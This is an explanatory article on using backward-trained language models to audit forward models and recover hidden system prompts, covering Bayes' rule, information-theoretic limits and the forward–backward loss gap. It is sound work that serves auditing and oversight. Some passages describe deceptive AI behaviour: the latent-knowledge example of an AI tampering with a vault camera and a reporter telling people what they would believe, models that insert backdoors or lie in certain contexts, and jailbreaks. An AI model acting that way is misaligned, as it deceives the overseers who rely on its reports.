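# Using backward-trained language models to audit what forward models know and conceal

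## What a backward-trained language model is

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Nearly all the models in public use, including those behind chatbots, learn to estimate how likely each continuation of a passage is from its opening. A backward-trained language model learns from the same sort of text, but it receives the end of a passage and predicts what came before. Researchers have built such models to study the statistics of language, to improve ordinary models and to attack them. Backward models can also be used for auditing, which means finding out from the outside how an AI system behaves and what shapes its behavior. For example, a backward model can generate a question that fits a given answer. It can also generate instructions that might have led to a strange output.

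Language models work on tokens, which are short strings that are either common words or pieces of rarer ones. A tokenizer cuts text into tokens from a fixed list. The list for GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, has 50,257 entries. At each position the model gives every token on the list a probability, and training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over tokens. The exponential of this average is called perplexity, and lower perplexity means better prediction.

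The prompt is the text that a user or developer gives the model, and the model produces its output by continuing that text one token at a time. A base model has been trained only to predict text. Companies train base models further to act as assistants. These post-trained models usually run with a system prompt, which contains instructions from the developer that come before the user's message and that the user normally doesn't see. The system prompt is the most common example of a hidden prompt, which is text that shaped an output but is not visible to the person examining it.

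### Two ways to factor one probability

A forward model, the ordinary kind, builds up the probability of a text of n tokens from left to right:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". A backward model starts at the other end:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(xₙ) × P(xₙ₋₁ | xₙ) × P(xₙ₋₂ | xₙ₋₁, xₙ) × … × P(x₁ | x₂, …, xₙ)

Both lines are exact because they follow from the chain rule of probability. A perfect forward model and a perfect backward model would therefore give any whole text the same probability, but they would divide it differently among the tokens. *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler, 2024) illustrates this with a tiny language made of the 81 multiplications of one digit by another, each with a two-digit product. In 3 × 4 = 12, a perfect forward model gives the 3 and the 4 a probability of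 1/9 each, which is a negative log-probability of about 2.2 apiece. The product adds nothing because the factors determine it. A perfect backward model starts with the final 2, which adds 1.91 because twelve of the 81 products end in 2. Four of those twelve are 12, so the 1 adds 1.10. One of those four has 4 as its second factor, so the 4 adds 1.39, and the 3 is then certain. The total is about 4.4 in both directions.

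The order in which a model processes text matters for an audit because it determines which conditional probabilities the model computes. A forward model starts with the prompt and computes the probability of an output given that prompt, whereas a backward model starts with the output and computes the probability of a prompt given that output, without searching over possible prompts.

The idea of predicting text backward predates computers that could do it. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon had a human subject guess a text letter by letter, first forward and then backward. On samples of 101 letters, the subject's first guess was right 70 times going forward and 66 times going backward, though the backward task felt much harder. Shannon noted in passing that the entropy, the average uncertainty about each letter, is the same for a reversed language as for the original.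 In practice, models trained in the two directions differ slightly in how well they predict text.

Later, backward models served mostly as parts of other systems. A 2002 study compared forward and backward trigram models, which predict a word from two neighbors on one side. A 2014 translation system did better when it read the source sentence backward. From 2016 on, dialogue researchers scored candidate replies in both directions to make conversation more varied. ELMo, a 2018 system for representing words as numbers, joined the internal states of a forward and a backward network.

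### Reversing the tokens

Building a modern backward model takes surprisingly little new machinery. Take the sentence "The guard unlocked the door." and suppose that the tokenizer cuts it into seven tokens:

The / guard / unlock / ed / the / door / .

The builder flips the order of the tokens and leaves each token's spelling alone:

. / door / the / ed / unlock / guard / The

It matters that the flip comes after tokenization, because reversing the letters first would give the tokenizer "dekcolnu", which it would split into pieces that hardly ever occur in normal text. The flipped sequence then goes into an ordinary transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models, in which each position can draw only on earlier positions. The training task is still to predict the next token. After ". door the ed", the correct next token is "unlock", which comes just before "ed" in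 the original sentence.

Papadopoulos and colleagues trained matched pairs of models this way, with the same data, tokenizer, architecture and settings in both directions. Only the special token that marks the start of a sequence needs care. For the backward model, they attached it to the end of the text before flipping, so that it came first for both models. *LEDOM* (Yin, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) used the same method for models of up to 7 billion parameters.

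To query the trained model, the user reverses the order of the answer's tokens, as in training, and enters them. The model then generates the question from its last token to its first, and the user reverses this output to read it.

Running a forward model in reverse does not produce this behavior, because its weights encode only how to use left-hand context. Fine-tuning, a short second round of training, takes less compute than training a backward model from scratch. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, fine-tuned a small forward model from Meta's Llama family on reversed pairs of questions and answers. They describe a reversed model as independently trained, with its own internal representations, but theirs started as a forward model, and they used it only to supply a fluent starting guess for a longer search. A result from a model like that is weak evidence of what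 full backward training would achieve.

Reversing the order of a text's tokens disrupts the grammar within each sentence as well as the order of the ideas. *Reverse Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024), which reverses whole paragraphs and documents, describes token reversal as the simplest and most extreme method, and perhaps not the best imitation of reasoning backward.

### Three things called a reverse model

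The literature uses "reverse" and "inversion" loosely, and the looseness causes trouble when someone wants to draw conclusions about a particular system.

A backward model as defined above models text in general. The preceding text it proposes for a passage reflects what tends to come before such passages in its training data. It has no connection to the target model, the forward model under audit, unless the target's outputs happen to resemble that data.

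An inverse model is a network trained on prompts and one target model's outputs to map those outputs back to the prompts. The network may well read and write from left to right. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) explicitly aims to invert a specific model rather than the general distribution of natural language. Its training examples therefore come from the target, and a further training step rewards prompts according to the log-probability that the target gives the desired output.

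The easiest way to work backward from an answer to a question is to prompt an ordinary forward model to do it. In *Time-Reversal Provides Unsupervised Feedback to LLMs*, Yerram, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) gave a forward model an instruction like "Generate a question that would result in the following answer" and compared it with a model they had trained from scratch on reversed tokens. They call both time-reversed language models, though only the second was trained on reversed text. The backward-trained model did better in most of their tests.

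Given the output "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that," a backward model trained on web pages might generate a customer-service exchange or a scene from a novel as the preceding text. An inverse model fitted to one company's chatbot would more likely generate the kind of request that chatbot refuses. A forward model prompted to guess the request would generate what it treats as a sensible one, which may be a good guess or a cliché. All three answers are plausible prompts, but only the inverse model's answer draws on evidence about this particular chatbot.

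Some systems fall between these types. The Nando Tezoh model reads backward but is specialized in question-and-answer pairs from a public dataset, not in any target's outputs. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes a single model that trains on every text twice, once as written and once reversed. It is a forward model because it always works from left to right, and it learns reversed text as a second language.

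### Three questions for an audit

An auditor who has an output may want to know which prompt produced it. There is one correct answer, which the developer's log would show, but even a good method can fail to find it from the output alone. In the multiplication language, for example, the product 12 could have come from 2 × 6, 6 × 2, 3 × 4 or 4 × 3. A perfect backward model would give each of these expressions a probability of one quarter, and could do no better.

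Or the auditor may ask which prompts would produce the output, whether or not anyone has used them. All four expressions are then correct, and anyone who can run the target can check a candidate by trying it. A 2025 post on the Alignment Forum, *eliciting bad contexts*, describes the safety version of the problem, in which a model behaves innocently in one situation but would insert a backdoor into code or lie in a related one. The task is to find the input that triggers the bad behavior before it happens in real use. The post concedes that if jailbreaks (inputs crafted to defeat a model's safety training) still work on a model, then some bad input always exists, and finding one may reveal nothing about how the model behaves when nobody is attacking it. Correct answers can also be useless to a human reader. Nando Tezoh and colleagues discuss pseudoprompts, unreadable strings of tokens that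 steer a model to a chosen output.

The hardest thing to get from a model is information that it holds and may use but leaves out of its output. Researchers call this problem eliciting latent knowledge. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates it with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor takes in camera footage and a planned series of actions and forecasts what the camera will show afterward. The system then picks actions whose forecast looks good to people. Some plans would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The footage would look fine, yet a predictor that forecasts it correctly must have taken the tampering into account. The natural remedy is to train an added component, the reporter, to answer questions about the vault, using easy cases in which people are sure of the truth. Two different kinds of reporter would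 pass that training. A direct translator converts the predictor's internal picture into human terms, and would reveal the tampering. A human simulator works out what a person watching the footage would believe, and would answer that the diamond is safe. Their answers are identical on the training cases, so good performance there cannot show which one the training has produced. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, locates the core difficulty in learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Recovering the input would not help the people here, because they already have the full list of actions and cannot tell what the actions do.

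The post on bad contexts suggests that its problem may be easier than uncovering latent knowledge, because it assumes that people can recognize a bad result once they find it. We lack that check for latent knowledge.

### What the auditor can see

Which methods an auditor can use depends on how much of the target the developer exposes. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) takes three terms from software testing. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inner workings, and white-box access covers everything, including the weights (the learned numbers that define the network). Access to documents and other information about how the company built and deployed the system is a separate category, called "outside-the-box" access. For work on prompts, it helps to split grey-box access in two.

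| What the auditor sees | Usual name | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the outputs | Black-box | Running a backward model on the text; training an inverse model on sampled outputs; trying out guessed prompts |
| Token probabilities | Grey-box | Measuring how strongly a guessed prompt favors the observed output |
| Internal states (activations) | Grey-box, or white-box if the auditor can also alter them | Looking for traces of the prompt, or of unreported information, inside the network |
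| Weights | White-box | Computing gradients, which show how changes to an input would change the output; retraining the model freely |

Papers draw the boundaries between these access levels differently. The 2024 paper classes fine-tuning as white-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box and reserves white-box for auditors who can also rewrite the training objective. If an audit report describes the access only as "grey-box", readers can't tell whether the auditors could fine-tune the model.

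In practice, outside evaluators often get little more than the access in the top row of the table. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators are frequently restricted to black-box access, sometimes including the model's written-out reasoning, and that those evaluating one 2025 Anthropic model had about a week. Developers have reason to withhold even token probabilities, because outsiders can use them to work out details of a model's size and architecture. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats black-box sampling with generous rate limits as the minimum for an audit, and expects higher levels of assurance to require probabilities, activations, weights or the right to modify the model. Restrictions are loosening somewhat. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announced that four outside organizations would work in a secure environment on the company's premises.

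A backward model needs the least access to the target of any method in the table, because it is a separate network that requires only a piece of the target's output. An auditor can run it on text from a product whose developer has granted no access. Developers sometimes share the hidden system prompt on request, and Charnock and colleagues list it among the minimal disclosures that a company might make to evaluators. An auditor who has received the prompt may still want to check that the product on sale uses only that prompt, and the product's public output may be the only evidence available.

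## How much an output can reveal about its prompt

An auditor who has only a product's public output needs to know how much that output could reveal about its prompt. The amount varies widely: a reply that opens with "Here is a haiku about autumn rain" nearly reveals the request, while a reply of "Yes" could follow millions of questions. Probability theory quantifies this difference and gives an upper limit on what any method, including a backward model, can infer from an output.

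### Bayes' rule for prompts

Let x be a prompt and y an output. The probability that both occur equals P(x) × P(y | x), and it also equals P(y) × P(x | y). Setting these products equal and dividing by P(y) gives Bayes' rule:

P(x | y) = P(y | x) × P(x) / P(y)

P(x) is the prior, the probability of the prompt before the auditor sees the output. P(y | x) is the likelihood, the probability that the model produces this output given this prompt. P(x | y) is the posterior, the probability of the prompt after the auditor has seen the output. The remaining term, P(y), is the sum of likelihood times prior over all possible prompts. It is the same for every candidate prompt, so it only scales the posteriors to sum to 1.

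Before testing a hypothetical shopping assistant, an auditor thinks there is a 90% chance that it has no hidden instruction, a 9% chance that its developer told it to promote a certain product, and a 1% chance that its developer told it to hide a defect in that product. The auditor asks for a recommendation and gets a glowing paragraph about the product. An assistant with no hidden instruction would write such a paragraph 2% of the time, and an assistant with either instruction would do so 10% of the time. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.018, 0.009 and 0.001. Dividing each of these by their sum, 0.028, gives posteriors of about 64%, 32% and 4%.

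| Hidden instruction | Prior | Likelihood of the output | Posterior after one output | After three | After very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.02 | 64% | 7% | 0% |
| Promote a product | 9% | 0.10 | 32% | 84% | 90% |
| Hide a defect | 1% | 0.10 | 4% | 9% | 10% |

After one glowing paragraph, the innocent explanation ("none") is still the most probable, even though either instruction would make such a paragraph five times as likely. If the auditor opens three fresh conversations and gets a glowing paragraph each time, the likelihoods multiply and the probability of "none" drops to 7%. Multiplying is valid only if the outputs are independent once the instruction is fixed, which is true of fresh conversations but not of three paragraphs from a single reply.

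The last two rows stay at 9 to 1 however many such outputs the auditor collects, because both instructions make the output equally likely. To tell the two instructions apart, the auditor has to ask a question that the assistant would answer differently under each. Suppose the auditor asks about the product's known faults, and the assistant omits the defect with probability 0.10 under no instruction, 0.20 under the instruction to promote and 0.90 under the instruction to hide. Two answers that omit the defect, added to the three glowing paragraphs, raise the probability of "hide a defect" from 9% to 69%.

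A backward model estimates the posterior directly, so an auditor can't combine several outputs just by multiplying their posteriors. Each posterior already includes the prior, so if the auditor ran the model on each of the three paragraphs separately and multiplied the results, the prior would be counted three times. After rescaling, "none" would come out at 89% instead of 7%. The auditor has to divide out the two extra copies, which requires an estimate of the prior that the backward model learned in training.

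Leaving out the prior is also a mistake. In the example, it would make promoting and hiding equally probable. It does more damage in a search over all possible strings, and Nando Tezoh and colleagues attribute pseudoprompts to this omission.

### The ceiling on every method

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The entropy H(X) is the uncertainty about the prompt X before seeing the output Y. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the output, averaged over all possible outputs. The difference is the mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), which measures how much an output reveals about its prompt on average.

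A single output can leave the auditor less certain than before. *Information measures*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, illustrates this with a pair of coin tosses, and the same can happen with the shopping assistant. The auditor starts out 90% sure that there is no hidden instruction, which corresponds to an entropy of 0.516 bits. One glowing paragraph raises the entropy to 1.11 bits, because there are now two serious candidates. But such paragraphs appear only 2.8% of the time, and their absence makes the auditor slightly more confident that there is no hidden instruction. Averaged over both cases, the entropy falls to 0.506 bits.

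Now let Z be whatever a method produces from the output, such as a guessed prompt or a suspicion score. The method sees Y but not X, so the prompt can affect Z only by way of the output. Information theorists write this as a chain, X → Y → Z. The data processing inequality holds for every such chain:

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

The proof uses two equal expressions for the information that Y and Z jointly carry about X: I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) and I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z). The term I(X;Z|Y) is zero, because Z adds nothing about the prompt once Y is fixed, and I(X;Y|Z) cannot be negative, so I(X;Y) is at least as large as I(X;Z). Xie summarizes the result in *Lecture 4*, from a university course on information theory: "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference."

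A backward model can't supply facts about this developer's choice of prompt that the output lacks, even though it was trained on billions of words of text. Its training can supply a better prior and a better likelihood, which help the auditor use everything the output contains. The same limit applies to latent knowledge. If a model's outputs would be the same whether or not it held some fact, they carry no information about whether it does. An auditor can raise the limit only with more outputs, better questions, or access to token probabilities and internal states.

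In the language of 81 multiplications, an expression picked at random has an entropy of 6.34 bits. Its product reveals 5.07 bits and leaves 1.27 bits of uncertainty. The 81 expressions share only 36 different products, and a guesser can choose only one expression for each product, so no amount of training can make it right more than 36 times out of 81, or 44% of the time.

Nobody can list all system prompts in this way, but Fano's inequality, which Xie also covers, turns leftover uncertainty into a minimum error rate. With N possible prompts,

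error rate ≥ (H(X|Y) − 1) / log₂ N

For the multiplications, this bound guarantees an error rate of at least 4%, but the true minimum is 56%, so the bound can be very loose. It is more useful when the uncertainty is large. If a developer picked one of a million equally likely system prompts and the output reveals 5 bits about the choice, every method of guessing the prompt will be wrong at least 70% of the time.

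Mutual information also cannot exceed the entropy of the output. A yes-or-no answer therefore reveals at most one bit, and an auditor would need at least 20 such answers to single out one prompt among a million.

### Why a long answer can pin down a short question

The joint uncertainty about a prompt and its output does not depend on which one the auditor learns first. It equals H(X) + H(Y|X), and it also equals H(Y) + H(X|Y). Rearranging gives

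H(Y|X) − H(X|Y) = H(Y) − H(X)

Yin and colleagues use this identity to argue for scoring answers backward. When answers are longer or more varied than questions, H(Y) is larger than H(X), so an answer leaves less uncertainty about its question than the question leaves about the answer. Suppose someone asks why the capital of Australia is Canberra and not Sydney. A model could write a 500-word reply in countless ways, which makes H(Y|X) large. But nearly all of those replies would mention Canberra, Sydney and the capital's location, and a reader could reconstruct the question from any of them.

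The identity fixes the difference between the two conditional entropies but not the size of either, so it does not by itself establish Yin and colleagues' conclusion that the backward direction gives a "tighter evaluation signal". Suppose questions have an entropy of 10 bits and answers 100. If each answer fully determines its question, H(X|Y) is 0 and H(Y|X) is 90. If the answers are independent of the questions, H(X|Y) is 10 and H(Y|X) is 100. The difference is 90 bits in both cases, but in the second the answers reveal nothing about the questions. A long answer can contain enough information to identify a short question, but whether it does depends on what the model writes.

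System prompts are often longer than the replies to them. A 20-word reply can reveal only a small part of a developer's 2,000 words of instructions. It might show that the assistant was told to be cheerful but leave the other instructions unknown.

How much an answer reveals about its system prompt depends heavily on the question. In *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) took eight standard sets of test questions and wrote three system prompts for each: an original, a paraphrase of it, and a prompt for a different task in the same field. Four commercial models answered 250 questions per set, three times under each prompt. The researchers then used a small language model to convert each answer into a list of numbers and measured how similar the answers were. On average, the choice of prompt explained 24.4% of the variation in similarity. The figure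 was 42.9% for GSM8K, a set of school math problems with worked solutions, and 1.7% for MMLU, a broad exam in which many questions have one standard answer whatever the system prompt.

These percentages measure how far outputs shift, not how much of a prompt anyone could reconstruct. The study tested whether a suspect product runs a copy of a known prompt, which is easier than reconstructing one. When both products used the same underlying model, the method reached an AUC (the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one) of 0.876. Chen and colleagues also selected the MMLU questions on which the original and the unrelated prompt had produced the most different answers, which raised the AUC on held-out questions from 0.878 to 0.980.

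They also worked out how fast confidence grows. If each question points to a true copy with probability p, and the questions are independent, a majority vote over T questions detects the copy with probability at least

1 − exp(−2T(p − ½)²)

With the measured p of 0.786, 25 questions give more than 98% confidence. When p is one half, the formula guarantees nothing, however many questions are asked. An auditor who tries to tell promotion from concealment by collecting more glowing paragraphs is in this position. Questions from one test set tend to be correlated, so real confidence grows more slowly than the formula implies.

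Post-training also changes how much an output reveals about its prompt, though the direction isn't obvious. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step, in base models and their post-trained versions. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), which includes a chapter based on the same work, reports that post-training sharply concentrates the probabilities. This reduces H(Y|X), the randomness of the output given the prompt. Since I(X;Y) also equals H(Y) − H(Y|X), the reduction makes a prompt easier to recover if different prompts still lead to different outputs. If post-training pushes the answers to many prompts toward the same few phrases, H(Y) shrinks too and the gain may disappear.

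### Whose prior and whose likelihood

Bayes' rule combines a prior and a likelihood, and an auditor needs the right version of each. The likelihood should be the target's, and the prior should reflect how often developers write each kind of system prompt. A backward model trained on web text has learned neither. Its training leads it to estimate

P_web(x | y) = P_web(y | x) × P_web(x) / P_web(y)

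Here P_web(x) is how often a text like x appears on the web, and P_web(y | x) is how often web writers follow it with y.

A wrong prior makes the model favor whatever is common online. The web is full of advertising and contains very few instructions to conceal a defect. Suppose the web's priors were 60% for "none", 39.9% for "promote a product" and 0.1% for concealing a defect, while the likelihoods stayed correct. One glowing paragraph would then put "promote a product" at 77% instead of 32%. Further outputs would correct part of this error, because "none" drops toward zero under either prior. But promotion would remain 399 times as probable as concealment, so the auditor would keep overlooking the rarer and more serious instruction.

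A wrong likelihood is worse, because more data can make the error grow. Suppose post-training has made the target enthusiastic about everything, so that it writes the glowing paragraph 10% of the time under all three instructions. The paragraph is then no evidence, so the correct posteriors stay at 90%, 9% and 1%. Suppose also that web writers with nothing to sell produce such a paragraph only 2% of the time. An auditor who relies on the web's likelihood will put "none" at 7% after three paragraphs and below one in a million after ten, and would accuse an innocent developer.

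Good evidence suggests that post-trained models write differently from humans. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) tested a detector on 600 texts from eight versions of a model. The detector was 97.33% accurate on the base version and perfect on versions trained on human preferences or for step-by-step reasoning. So even a base model's text does not match human text closely, and post-training widens the gap.

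The gap also shows in behavior. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and measured how well models predicted each person's responses. Base models predicted better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The average differences were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. In Alibaba's Qwen family, though, the gap for instruction-following models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Pressing a key in a word test differs greatly from writing product recommendations, so this is only indirect evidence about prose. If the trend holds for prose too, a backward model trained on human text will become a worse guide to each new generation of chatbots.

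One remedy is to train the inverse model on text the target itself generates. In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) reject natural text for the main training because the inverse model would learn to predict the dataset's prompts instead of inverting the target. They have the target generate text from each token in its vocabulary, then train the inverse model on that text reversed. A short second round uses the target's responses to prompts from an existing dataset. This brings the likelihood much closer to the target's. The prior still depends on which starting tokens and prompts the experimenters choose, and these need not match what developers actually write.

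Nando Tezoh and colleagues start a search from a backward model's guess at the question, and either a forward or a backward model can then suggest edits. The forward model scores each candidate by the probability of the question times the probability of the answer given the question. The program always accepts an edit that improves the score and sometimes accepts one that doesn't, with odds that correct for how readily the suggesting model proposes each change. If the search runs long enough, errors in the backward model affect its speed but not which questions it ends up favoring. But the prior is now the forward model's estimate of how probable a question is, which is again not a record of what developers do.

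### When outputs identify their prompt

Although outputs leave much open, an auditor who can compute a model's probabilities can in principle recover a hidden prompt from enough of them. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, proved that enough data from a prompted model singles out the prompt. They study subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that seems unrelated to it. In the standard experiment, researchers give one model a system prompt to love cats, then have it continue lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists can come to prefer cats, even though the lists never mention cats.

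Call the true system prompt s*, and let s be any candidate. For each query q and response y in the data, the auditor computes −log P(y | q, s), which is low when the candidate makes the response probable. The average of this quantity over the data is the candidate's loss. With unlimited data, the loss splits into two parts:

loss(s) = entropy of the responses under s* + KL divergence between the responses under s* and under s

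The first part is the same for every candidate. The second part, the KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise. The true prompt makes it zero, so no candidate can have a lower loss than the true prompt.

The remaining possibility is a tie, in which two prompts give every response to every query exactly the same probability. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) rules out identical internal states for different prompts, and Hu and colleagues extend that proof to output probabilities. They show that if a model starts from random weights and trains for a finite number of steps, the chance that two different prompts produce identical distributions is zero. The proof treats weights as exact real numbers, but computers round them.

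This doesn't contradict the shopping assistant example, where the odds between two instructions stayed at 9 to 1 however many outputs the auditor counted. The auditor counted only one kind of output, which both instructions made equally likely. The theorem uses all the outputs at their true frequencies, and the two instructions must differ in how likely they make at least one of them.

The difference may be very small, so the proof's first condition, unlimited data, is demanding. On average, each output shifts the log odds toward the true prompt by the KL divergence. If the divergence is 0.001, an auditor who starts at 9 to 1 against the true prompt needs about 2,200 outputs to reach even odds.

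The second condition is that the responses come from the model at temperature 1. Temperature sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities before it picks each token, and a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. A lower temperature sharpens them, and the resulting distribution may not match the one that any prompt produces at temperature 1. The candidate with the lowest loss is then the closest match but not necessarily the true prompt. It might be one that makes the model more predictable. Many systems run at other temperatures. For example, Chen and colleagues sampled at 0.7, and Suhail and colleagues sampled at 0.9 and also excluded improbable tokens.

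Such exclusions break the third condition, that nobody filters the responses. A developer who blocks certain replies before they reach the user also changes the distribution. An auditor who knew the temperature and the filter could in principle account for both, but an outsider usually knows neither.

Hu and colleagues' experiments only partly meet these conditions, since they used 10,000 responses per dataset and discarded badly formatted ones. Even so, the true prompts had an average loss of 0.410 on held-out data, against 0.523 for an empty prompt. If these losses are averaged per token in natural logarithms, as is usual, the true prompt makes each token about 12% more probable on average, which compounds to a factor of about 80,000 over 100 tokens. A guessed prompt is therefore easy to check, but finding the true prompt among all possible strings is much harder. Hu and colleagues' search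 algorithm, SALVE, recovers approximations to the true prompt, not its exact wording.

The number lists also show why the choice of likelihood matters. They carry information about cats that no human reader can see. A backward model trained on web text would probably miss it too, because the link between those particular numbers and a fondness for cats exists only in the probabilities of the model that wrote them.

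## Why text is harder to predict backward

Even an auditor who had the right prior and the right likelihood would need a network that estimates the posterior well. Here backward models have a small handicap: when researchers train a forward and a backward model on the same text, the backward one usually predicts it slightly worse. This is puzzling, because the chain rule gives both models the same target. Let P be the true distribution of texts, and let P→ and P← be the distributions that the forward and the backward model have learned. Like the loss of a candidate prompt, the average loss on a whole text is an entropy plus a KL divergence:

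forward loss = H(P) + KL(P ‖ P→)

backward loss = H(P) + KL(P ‖ P←)

The entropy H(P) is the same in both lines, so any difference in loss must come from the KL terms. A higher backward loss therefore means the network learned the same text less well backward than forward.

### The size of the gap

Papadopoulos and colleagues trained matched pairs of forward and backward models on CC-100, a collection of filtered web pages in many languages. Their main English and French models had 405 million parameters and a context of up to 256 tokens, and were trained on about 27 billion tokens. In English, the forward model finished with a loss of 2.880 nats per token (one nat is about 1.44 bits) and the backward model with 2.902, a gap of 0.76%. In French, the losses were 2.788 and 2.862, a gap of 2.65%. These gaps compound with each token, so over 100 tokens the English backward model gives a typical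 text a probability about 9 times lower than the forward model does, and the French one about 1,600 times lower.

The backward model did worse than the forward model in all eleven languages the researchers tried, including Arabic and Hebrew, which are written right to left (the tokens still follow the spoken order), and Tagalog, which puts the verb first. English had the smallest gap, and the researchers couldn't explain why the size varies so much between languages.

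The forward model's advantage over the backward model grew with model size. At 4.9 million parameters, the English backward model was 0.33% better than the forward one. The forward advantage also grew as the context lengthened from 16 to 512 tokens, which suggests that it comes from connections between distant parts of a text. Older recurrent networks showed the same pattern with smaller gaps.

Two controls rule out tokenization and random starting weights as explanations for the gap. Tokenizers learn their list of tokens from forward text, so they might favor the forward direction. The team reversed the Greek and French data letter by letter, built new tokenizers from it and retrained the models, but the gap barely changed. They also trained the Greek models four times from different random starting weights, and the gap was 2.46 ± 0.18%.

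In *Reversal Blessing*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues at Apple (2025) extended the comparison to larger models. They trained pairs of forward and backward models with 2 and 8 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens of English web text, and the backward loss was 2.1% to 2.4% higher. On the dataset they used for both sizes, the gap was 0.051 nats per token at each size, and the percentage was higher at 8 billion parameters only because the overall loss was lower.

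### Multiplying and factoring

Some operations are easy in one direction and hard in the other, even though they lose no information. Multiplying 89 by 97 to get 8,633 takes four single-digit multiplications and some adding. The simplest way to recover the factors is to divide 8,633 by each prime in turn, and 23 primes fail before 89 works. The product still determines the factors, because no other pair of primes gives 8,633. Multiplication is still quick for numbers hundreds of digits long, but factoring is hard enough to have long protected encrypted messages.

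Papadopoulos and colleagues turned this into a language. Each line contains two primes below 100,000, the smaller one first, followed by their product. They trained a forward and a backward model on 100 million such lines. The table gives each model's average loss in nats on each part of a line, next to a perfect model's loss.

| | Smaller prime | Larger prime | Product | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
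| Perfect forward model | 8.98 | 8.67 | 0 | 17.6 |
| Trained forward model | 8.98 | 8.67 | 4.55 | 22.2 |
| Perfect backward model | 0 | 0 | 17.64 | 17.6 |
| Trained backward model | 0.02 | 8.41 | 21.56 | 30.0 |

The forward model predicted the primes as well as possible but multiplied them imperfectly, which added 4.55 nats to its loss. The backward model's loss was more than 12 nats above the minimum. About 4 of those nats came from predicting the product, because the model couldn't distinguish products of two primes from other numbers. Seeing the product then reduced its loss on the larger prime by only 0.57 nats, less than one bit. Given both the product and the larger prime, it predicted the smaller one almost perfectly, since that requires only division.

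If the primes are the prompt and their product is the output, the output completely determines the prompt. The data processing inequality would therefore allow an audit to recover the prompt perfectly, but the trained backward model recovers almost nothing about the first prime it has to predict.

Zhang and colleagues tried to separate the effect of ambiguity from the difficulty of the calculation. They trained forward and backward models on nearly all multiplications of numbers up to four digits, then tested them with four candidate products, three of which had one wrong digit. The forward model chose correctly 99.8% of the time. The backward model, which judged each product by how probable it made the two factors, was correct 59.7% of the time. Many products have several pairs of factors, so the researchers also supplied one factor and scored only the other, which leaves a single right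 answer. Accuracy rose only to 60.9%, so the difficulty was mostly in the calculation. But the result depends on the format. When the lines began with the product and the wrong options had altered factors, a forward model that had to go from product to factors scored 97.8%.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general form of the argument using one-way functions, which are quick to compute but infeasible to invert. Suppose such a function turns a random string of n bits into another string, with exactly one input for each output. Then for any predictor with a realistic time limit (polynomial time), the total uncertainty is greater backward than forward, by a margin that grows faster than log n. The proof assumes that one-way functions of this kind exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

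As a corollary, a time-limited model that fits the forward direction of a one-way function cannot also satisfy Bayes' rule, even though the true probabilities do. This matters for audits because a forward network's prior times its likelihood may disagree with a backward network's posterior, even if both trained on unlimited data.

Finzi and colleagues also trained models on chess games. Some models received the moves before the final board, and others received the board first. Working out the board from the moves is simple, but the reverse requires reconstructing a whole game. Putting the board first gave a higher loss, but only when the models had enough computing power, much as the gap in English appeared only in larger models. By the researchers' measure, models trained with the board first also learned more structure from the data, so a higher loss doesn't always mean that a model has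 learned less.

### From arithmetic to language

Ordinary prose contains few factoring problems, so Papadopoulos and colleagues offer a second mechanism, based on sparsity. A rule is sparse if each part of its result depends on only a few parts of the input. Take four bits x₁ to x₄ and compute four new ones, where + means addition that discards any carry, so that 1 + 1 = 0:

y₁ = x₁, y₂ = x₁ + x₂, y₃ = x₂ + x₃, y₄ = x₃ + x₄

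A forward model that has read x needs at most two bits to predict each bit of y. A backward model reads y and must first recover x₄, which equals y₁ + y₂ + y₃ + y₄, so it needs all four bits. With 25 bits arranged in the same way, it would need all 25. Sparse rules like this one usually have less sparse inverses, and models trained on 25-bit versions with random rules learned the sparser rules more easily.

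The researchers suggest that language is sparse in the forward direction because people learn it by predicting what comes next, so new ways of speaking spread only if they are small changes for a forward listener. The same change can be large and complicated for someone predicting backward. To test this, they trained a forward and a backward model on the same artificial language, altered a few entries in its rule, and trained both models briefly on the new version. After six alterations, the forward model adapted better, with a loss of 0.367 against the backward model's 0.387. After two alterations, the difference was within the margin of error.

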